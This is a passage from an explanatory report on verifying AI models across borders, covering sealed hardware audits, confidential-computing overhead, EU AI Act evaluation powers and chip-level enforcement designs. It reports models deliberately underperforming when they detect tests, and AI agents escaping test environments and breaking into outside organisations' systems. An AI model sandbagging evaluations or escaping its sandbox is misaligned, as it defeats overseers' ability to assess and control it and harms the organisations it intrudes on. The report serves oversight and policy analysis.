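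The two sides still have to decide where to put the machine. Its owner may be able to extract its keys, as TEE.fail showed, and could then read both sides' secrets or sign a false pass. Leaked weights do more lasting harm than leaked questions, so the machine should probably not be in the auditor's country. But if the developer owns it, the developer has both the most to gain from a false pass and the best chance to forge one. A cloud company in a third country is a reasonable compromise if both sides trust the company to guard the machine.

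Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to break more than one system. But each machine receives the model's weights and the audit questions, so breaking one system is enough to leak them.

### Linking the tested model to a service abroad

A signed pass shows that a particular file was tested, but it doesn't tell a customer in Kuala Lumpur whether the service answering her questions runs the same file. To show this, the service must also run in a trusted execution environment. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the machine downloads the audit statement from the public log before loading the model. It then hashes the model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement.

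The customer encrypts her question for that machine. She receives the answer along with a signed record of the model's hash, her question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is dangerous, she can show a regulator that the audited model gave it. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use similar records in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

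Any change to the weights, harmless or dangerous, breaks the link, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new test. The hash can't help with that because it shows only that the file changed, not how much the model's behaviour did.

A developer can also change how a model behaves without altering its main weights. It can attach an adapter, which is a small additional file, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives the model before the user's question. If the service measures only the main weights, both changes go unnoticed. Microsoft's confidential service for running models deals with part of this problem. Its published attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

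Tools are harder to cover. A calculator program can run inside the sealed machine, which can hash it like any other file. A web search brings in outside pages that change every day, so a hash can identify which search tool the model used but not which pages the model will read later. If the auditor tested the model without tools, a pass is weak evidence about a service that lets the same model run programs or send emails.

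The tested model and the deployed one are sometimes different files. The first prototype could not hold a full-size model, so the protocol lets a sealed machine compress the weights and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The developer can then test the small version and deploy the large one. The statement proves the small version's origin, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly and the full-precision model answered 58.9%, though part of the gap came from a different limit on text length. They gave toxic answers about equally often, 2.4% and 2.6% of the time. If only the full model has a dangerous skill, a test of the compressed version could be badly misleading.

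An operator could also keep one sealed machine for inspectors and serve everyone else from an ordinary one. Inspectors would get valid records however often they checked. To prevent this, each customer's own software would have to verify the record that comes with every answer, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

### Property attestation

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends remote attestation to "properties", which are statements about how a model or dataset was made or what it did. For example, a developer could prove, without revealing either model or the data, that it made model B by fine-tuning model A on a particular dataset. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset.

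The system runs each operation inside a protected virtual machine connected to a GPU in confidential-computing mode. It hashes the inputs and outputs and adds the hashes to the main processor's signed report, along with an attestation from the GPU. A verifier can chain reports together. For example, if one report shows that fine-tuning produced model B, and another shows that model B gave a certain answer, the verifier can trace the answer back to the training data.

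Large datasets present a difficulty because they don't fit into protected memory. The records stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter them, and the training program reads them in random order. An ordinary hash of everything read would differ with each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the results:

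*H* = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*dₙ*, *n*)

Here *dᵢ* is the record at position *i*. The multiplication uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which keeps *H* from growing too long. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so an honest run always gives the same *H*. If the owner replaces a record or swaps two records, *H* changes.

The researchers tested this on an Intel server with one Nvidia H100. In the first three rows of the table, the data stayed on disk.

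| Operation | Model | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion) | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Multiple-choice test | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat with 50 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single question | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

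The paper's summary gives an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. The increases in the table are larger mainly because the researchers divide the extra time by the new, longer run time, while the table divides it by the original run time. The single question takes three times as long because hashing the 15-gigabyte model takes about 27 seconds, regardless of the conversation's length. At that speed, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour. A service that kept the weights in protected memory could hash them once and reuse the result.

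An extra minute on an eight-minute test hardly matters for an audit, but model size is a bigger limitation. The team trained only GPT-2 from scratch, which is tiny by current standards, and assumes that a model fits into one GPU's memory. It leaves training across many machines to future work, so PAL\*M can't yet show how a developer trained a leading model.

The team also checked its protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, and found that the security guarantees held. The proof assumes that the hardware works as intended and excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail. As with firmware, a dataset's hash is of little use until a trusted party has examined the data.

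### From stand-in files to a commercial model

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's cloud, using sealed machines without GPUs. They ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The model generated 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours in the sealed machine and four minutes on the GPU.

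The researchers put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their price figures show that this ratio is for an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. The sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They expected sealed GPUs to reduce the gap to as little as five times, and later measurements on GPUs found a much smaller gap than that.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that OpenMined ran on a sealed H100 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. As harmless stand-ins for their secrets, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which is public, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of the model and data, and both organisations approved the code before it ran on the files they had supplied.

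The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. Participants asked for a simpler sign that the result was sound, like the lock icon in a browser. The researcher could see the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which a developer would normally want to hide.

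In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google doesn't publish, on a sealed H100 in Google's cloud. *Double Blind Evals* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined says that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

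The Singapore test is close to the cross-border audit this approach is meant for, since a government body tested a foreign company's secret model with secret questions. But the machine was in Google's own cloud, so Singapore had to trust the hardware to keep its questions from the company with physical control of the machine. Google has little reason to attack its own servers for a set of test questions, and doing so would risk its reputation as a cloud provider. A developer facing a ban on its most profitable model would have a stronger motive to attack the hardware.

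NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's files. It intends to use the results in voluntary standards, which could eventually spare each pair of organisations from negotiating its own procedure.

### What confidential computing costs on GPUs

Any slowdown from the protection matters less for an hour-long test than for a service that must prove, all year, which model gives every answer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this slowdown on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They ran each workload once with confidential computing switched on and once with it off. The last row of the table gives an older figure from Chrapek and colleagues, who compared two rented machines.

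| Workload | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 × B200 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 × B200 | about 3% |
| Answering questions, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 × B200 | 34–39% |
| Training models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 8 × B200 | 10–13% |
| Answering questions, Llama2 7B (2025) | 1 × H100 | 4–8% |

The Blackwell and Hopper figures come from different models and software, so they don't show how much faster the newer chip handles encryption. The Blackwell paper comes from Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, would benefit from low figures, though it also publishes the high ones.

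The extra time on Blackwell has two main sources. The main processor sends instructions to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each. One measured system sent about 185 instructions for every step of text it generated, adding more than 2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions. The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Standard software copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU goes on working, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. With modified software, the loss on a single GPU fell to around 1%, though with a different model.

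The other source of delay is traffic between GPUs. A large model is spread over several chips, which constantly exchange partial results, and encrypting those exchanges uses up 10–18% of the connection's capacity. In one series of tests on eight GPUs, the loss of speed was 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens but 14.4% for answers of 256. An audit made up of multiple-choice questions would therefore be slowed more than one with long answers, but a ten-hour test would still take less than twelve hours.

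For a year-round service with 1,000 GPUs, a 3% loss is like giving up 30 chips, which a company might accept to enter a regulated market, while a 39% loss is like giving up 390. An operator with unmodified software could honestly report that confidential computing is too expensive.

Encrypted links between GPUs are the most useful hardware change for sealed tests. Chrapek and colleagues explain that the H100 doesn't protect its direct connections to other GPUs, so several H100s have to exchange data through the main processor, which is much slower. In practice, this limits a sealed test to a model that fits on one chip, or about 30 billion parameters. Blackwell encrypts the direct connections, so the 229-billion-parameter model could run across four or eight chips with little loss of performance. They add that Blackwell also encrypts its own memory, which the H100 does not, but they couldn't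 test a Blackwell chip.

Models that need more than one server are still difficult to test this way, because confidential mode blocks the fast path between a GPU's memory and the network, and data has to go through the main processor instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the model, or how long start-up and attestation take. They also assumed the hardware was secure. Where Fleet Intelligence can't attest chips in confidential-computing mode, a neocloud might have to choose between proving to BIS which chips it has and proving to customers which model it runs.

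### What a sealed test leaves out

A signature makes a test result harder to forge but does not improve the test. One of the three tests in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues measures how often a model gives toxic answers in conversation. A model could pass it and still help someone write malware. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test's quality. Having a regulator review the questions in confidence would help, if its staff understand them.

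Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in tests. If a model hides a dangerous skill because it detects the test, the sealed machine will still sign the misleading score. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to recognise them, but a model might still detect that it is being tested because it is given a long series of exam questions.

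Good auditors also change their approach as they learn. If a model refuses a request, they try different wording, give it tools or examine its internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), which Schnabl and colleagues cite, argues against relying only on a model's answers. A sealed machine could run tests of the model's internal workings, but both sides would have to agree on the code beforehand. If an auditor revised the code 50 times and each revision took as long to prepare and approve as the one in the 2024 trial, that work alone would take about 22 hours.

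The developer could save time by approving a general program that lets the auditor type any question and read the answer. This would be much closer to an ordinary audit, but it would also reveal more information. With enough answers, an auditor could train an imitation of the model. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users of their sealed service might extract parts of a model through their questions. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the risk but also restrict a thorough auditor.

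The public log contains only models that someone has submitted. A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell access to a more capable one through a different service that has no signed records. Regulators could prohibit services without such records, but they would have to find them first, and a company that runs a model only for its own staff offers no service to check. A developer that expects to fail can also decline the test unless a contract or law requires it.

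## The EU's power to inspect AI models developed abroad

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026, developers that refuse an evaluation have risked a fine. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this work. By early December 2026, the Commission said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information.

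### How the law reaches a developer with no European office

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Mondaq, *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*). A company in California places a model on that market when it sells access to a customer in Lyon, even if all its servers are in Texas. It also does so when it builds the model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission makes an exception for some models that a company uses only internally, but not for models with "systemic risk".

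Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware that holds them.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a model there. Article 54 requires the representative to keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and to answer the AI Office's requests (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers of openly published models need a representative only if the model poses systemic risk.

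The provider's representative gives the Commission an address in Europe and a set of documents, but it need not have the model's weights or any control over the servers. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, it must end its contract and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office then has no local contact until the provider appoints another representative.

Providers of models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the EU's rules.

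### What the Commission may demand

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers corrective measures, and *Article 101* covers fines. The corrective measures include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. The largest possible fine is

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

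The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the AI Act's rules on models, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with almost no sales.

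*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the steps of an evaluation under Article 92.

1. The AI Office establishes a ground for the evaluation. Either the documents it obtained under Article 91 were not enough to judge whether the provider obeys the Act, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt the second kind of evaluation. The AI Office must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
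2. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission requests access, giving its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. It also specifies the technical means of access and can set a minimum speed, so a provider can't comply with an interface too slow to use.
4. The provider opens the model. The simplest access is through an application programming interface (API), which lets evaluators send questions over the internet. The Commission may also ask for source code, weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.
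5. The Commission's staff or independent experts run the tests. In choosing an expert, the Commission considers any shared ownership or staff with a provider, and any contracts during at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.
6. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask for safeguards. It can also restrict or withdraw the model where necessary.

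The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act, it can block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings.

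The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' questions, so that the developer can't see them. But the provider runs the servers, and evaluators who connect through an API can't confirm that the logging is off. They also can't tell whether they are testing the same model that European customers use. Access to the hosting infrastructure would make both kinds of cheating harder, if the evaluators know where to look.

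The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If a model were tested there, its developer would not see the test questions. But the developer would have to send the Commission the model's weights and trust it to protect them from thieves and foreign intelligence services.

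### From the first requests to planned proceedings

The Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some of the companies were Chinese, but the Commission has not named them.

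One set of questions dealt with copyright and training data, and another with safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. These questions bear on whether a developer can safely place its weights on servers abroad. But the companies are describing their own security, and a false answer would be hard to detect from Brussels.

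In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions about the incidents the previous Friday (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 9 November 2026). She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

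Virkkunen added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. Even with a legal duty to report incidents, a company can't report one it hasn't noticed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not imposed a fine or announced an evaluation under Article 92.

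A case could fail if the Act doesn't cover the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts think this exemption applies. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act begins to apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

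The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it. This argument is fairly strong against OpenAI and Anthropic, which already sell models covered by the article in Europe, but it would be much weaker against a laboratory that has never released a model there.

The AI Office may struggle to investigate many companies at once. It has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports.

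### Servers, staff and secrets outside the EU

EU officials in Brussels can query a model hosted in Texas, but they can't enter the data centre without American consent. According to Mondaq, Article 75a includes a power to inspect a provider's premises and interview people. This power covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including products a developer builds on its own model, but not the model itself. Even for those products, it gives EU officials no right to act in the United States.

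Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. A team in San Francisco would need the company's agreement and probably the US government's tolerance. Lena adds that access alone would not settle what counts as "safe" or when a developer has tested enough, questions that developers still partly decide for themselves.

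A provider cannot use trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access, but the Commission and its experts must keep the secrets confidential. If a case leads to formal findings, the Commission can limit who sees the sensitive documents. The developer still has reason to worry about leaks, since every additional person who can reach the weights is another possible source.

Foreign law can be a harder obstacle to inspection. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the government's approval. The AI Office may not count as such a body, but a cautious Chinese company would ask for approval first. Article 92 of the AI Act makes no exception for a provider whose own government forbids it to comply.

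A Chinese developer could therefore break one law by obeying the other. The highest fine for a company under the Chinese law is 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000), while the EU can fine even a small company up to €15 million. But Chinese authorities can also fine the managers responsible and revoke the company's business licence, so a company with most of its staff and customers in China would almost certainly obey the Chinese law.

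The law blocks some parts of an inspection more than others. If the developer runs its model on servers in Frankfurt, evaluators can test that copy without taking data out of China. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can download them without anyone's permission. Records of the training data, internal tests and security incidents would probably still be in China, and investigators often need them to establish what a company knew.

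### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit files

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China barred the board from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets, but more than 200 Chinese companies still sold shares in New York.

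The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 set a penalty for the refusal. If the board could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the US securities regulator had to ban trading in the company's shares. The board formally found in December 2021 that China was denying it access, so the first bans would have come in 2024. Congress was also considering a bill to shorten the limit to two years, and passed it at the end of 2022.

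In August 2022, the board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and question the staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive items, such as personal data, but not copy them. More than 30 of the board's staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong. In December, the board announced that it had received full access for the first time.

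With this access, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The board said that such high rates are not unusual in a first inspection. The work also required a large team, and one of that size would occupy most of the AI Office's safety unit for two months.

Refusing access to audit files was costly because the United States could stop trading in Chinese companies' shares in New York without any help from China. Companies and investors could foresee the date when trading would stop, and the regulator had no discretion to drop the matter. Chinese companies and their shareholders would have borne the loss, so they had good reason to press Beijing for a deal. China's own laws restricted access to audit files too, but the government that made them could authorise an exception.

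The threat did not work on every company. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Companies with the most sensitive records may prefer to give up a market than accept inspections, and so might a developer whose government uses its best model for secret work.

### Whether losing the European market is a comparable threat

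The AI Act's nearest equivalent to the stock-market ban is the power to withdraw a model from the EU market. This could seriously threaten an American developer with many paying customers in Europe, but unlike the ban, withdrawal has no fixed date. The Commission has to decide in each case whether withdrawal is necessary, while the developer and its government argue against it.

American pressure could influence that decision. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). European companies that depend on a leading American model might also lobby Brussels on the developer's behalf, because losing the model would hurt them.

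Withdrawing a model from the market is least effective when anyone can download its weights. The Commission could stop the developer from offering the model in Europe and stop companies there from selling it, but copies already on people's computers would keep working. A developer that gives its model away may also earn little in Europe, so it would lose less by leaving.

Control over chip exports gives the US government a means of pressure closer to the stock-market ban. BIS can refuse the next shipment without anyone else's cooperation, and it could make inspection of the models in a data centre a condition of a licence. The EU has no comparable control over Nvidia's chips. Whichever government applied such pressure, a rule that automatically cut off access after a fixed period without inspection would be harder to bargain away than one that left the decision to officials.

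### Could one audit serve several governments?

A developer may soon face audits under several sets of rules. An Illinois law will require audits of AI developers from 2028. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

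Sharing the tests would save time and reduce the number of people who handle the weights. If an auditor measures how well a model can attack computer networks, the score is equally informative in Brussels and Springfield if the model and test conditions are the same. Both governments could use a signed record from a sealed test to confirm that the score belongs to one particular file. Each government would still have to judge whether the developer had complied with that government's laws.

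EU law makes it hard for the same auditor to serve both the accord and the Commission. If OpenAI hired a firm for its audit under the accord, that contract would count against the firm's independence when the Commission chose experts to evaluate OpenAI's models. The Commission could still appoint the firm, but it would have to explain why it trusted it. The rule is sensible because the developer pays the firm. OpenAI could also submit the firm's report as evidence, and the Commission could repeat a few of the tests to check the results.

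Under Article 39 of the AI Act, organisations from a country that has an agreement with the EU can be authorised to certify some "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems, but the article doesn't cover evaluations of general-purpose models. In financial auditing, the PCAOB can rely partly on the work of foreign regulators that it considers independent enough. A similar arrangement for AI would need a competent public regulator on each side. The accord doesn't create one, and Illinois can't sign a treaty for the United States.

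The audits also examine different things. An auditor accredited to count exported chips in Malaysia would not learn whether the models running on them are safe, and testing a model does not require knowing where its chips are. A combined audit would require a team with both skills and a legal right to enter the data centre.

### No duty to use hardware attestation

None of these rules requires hardware attestation. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to secure them but does not specify how, and the European Commission's regulation on evaluations does not mention attestation. Companies must put a qualified electronic signature on documents they send to the Commission, but the signature identifies only the sender, not the model or chip that produced a result. The American stock-market law relied on inspectors reading files, and the White House accord creates no legal duties.

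The Commission could probably ask for attestation in a particular case, because its request can specify the technical means and conditions of access. It might require the provider to run the model in a trusted execution environment for the test and to supply signed records from its commercial service. The Commission has not announced a demand for either.

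## Chips that would enforce an international agreement

Under export controls, the United States sets the terms, and a buyer in Johor or Shanghai accepts them or goes without the chips. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would have to let the other check its data centres, because neither would keep to the limits for long if it suspected the other of cheating.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. They would also have to confirm that a state's declared models came from the work it reported and have the properties the agreement requires, such as a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. The researchers consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes small companies and universities.

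Enforcement must not expose weights, training data or code. A government that let its rival copy its best model during an inspection would probably lose more than it gained from the agreement. Sealed tests can protect these secrets for a small model on one chip, but leading developers train on many thousands of chips at once.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

After a summit in late September 2026, the US and China agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The US calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

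The channel was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also work out how to share ways of testing advanced systems. Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

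It would also be very hard to verify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a security processor inside a drone might one day report which limits its software operates under. But nobody knows how to stop an army from swapping that processor out when a war starts.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers are more ambitious, arguing in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. So far, the two governments have mostly discussed warnings and test methods, which need much less verification than a limit on AI development would.

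### The enclosure and the guarantee processor

The most ambitious design for checking declared work is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which the British research funder ARIA commissioned a team to study. A flexHEG seals an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a much simpler computer, called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.

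Suppose an agreement bans training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the model passes certain tests. A training run could then proceed as follows.

1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor obtains approval for that list from an outside body, along with the public keys of the other chips on it.
2. Each guarantee processor creates an encryption key and shares it only with the approved chips. It encrypts whatever its AI chip sends, so a chip outside the declared cluster receives only ciphertext.
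3. As training proceeds, the guarantee processors monitor the data and instructions that pass through them and count the operations. They exchange signed counts, which gives the whole cluster one total.
4. As the total approaches 10²⁶, they require the tests. They can block further training if the model fails.
5. At the end, they sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The statement reveals neither the exact number nor the weights.

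The encryption takes some computing power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume about 75 operations for each byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring GPUs and perform 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so encrypting that traffic would take

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of its capacity, or an equivalent amount of dedicated circuitry. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

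The enclosure might contain a mesh of fine conductors whose resistance changes when someone drills through it. Battery-powered sensors would detect the change and erase the keys or destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor into it. This mechanism would operate separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Tamper-evident hardware is enough to check past computation if inspectors can visit. Enforcing a promise about future computation requires a chip that disables itself when someone tampers with it, because otherwise a state could openly break the enclosure and keep computing.

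Small security devices already have strong enclosures, but an AI chip is harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall meant to keep attackers out. Technicians also can't open the enclosure to replace a failed part, so a large enclosure would need spare chips inside. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available now, and that nobody knows what this would cost per chip.

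A guarantee processor also cannot detect what someone intends to do with a result. A company looking for flaws in its own software may run the same computation as an attacker looking for flaws in someone else's.

### Rules and the signatures that change them

The guarantee processor can produce evidence, which the chip's owner may show to an inspector. It can also enforce rules stored in its firmware. To change the rules, an agreed number of states would have to sign an update, much as several parties can share the signing key for ordinary firmware.

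*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. A state could then not keep the old rules by ignoring the new ones. But the deadline also means that a state's refusal to sign an update could stop the chips, rather than just leave the old rules in force.

Suppose five states hold keys and any four can approve an update. If two of them refuse to sign updates, every chip under the agreement stops within three months. The signatories could avoid this by letting old firmware keep running during a deadlock, but then its known security flaws would remain.

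The same proposal summarises a simple game-theoretic model of when rivals would keep an agreement. The agreement is stable if cheating gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power. A rough calculation shows why these values are close to the limit. If keeping the balance is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, a cheating state can expect

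0.75 × (1 − 0.10) × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost exactly what it would have if it complied. Faster detection lowers the first number and makes cheating less attractive. But the result depends heavily on what leaders believe. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% would have a stronger reason to cheat, even with perfect chips.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing needs no guarantee processor. A chip works only until its licence runs out, so an authority can stop it by not issuing another. This can stop a smuggled chip even if it has no internet connection through which to receive an order to switch off. Congressman Bill Foster's plan to require licences for advanced processors relies on the same principle.

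Petrie's firmware version, proposed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would use security features that Nvidia's documents suggest the H100 already has. It mainly requires signed firmware and a block on returning to older versions that lack the licence check. Owners could, however, save up licences and keep computing for a while after the authority stopped issuing them. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU would slow to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping. It resembles Intel On Demand, through which Intel charges customers to unlock features.

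A skilled attacker might defeat a firmware check at a single point, for instance by disturbing the power supply as the chip verifies a signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right.

1. When the chip starts, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
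2. Each block generates a random number, and the owner sends these numbers to the authority.
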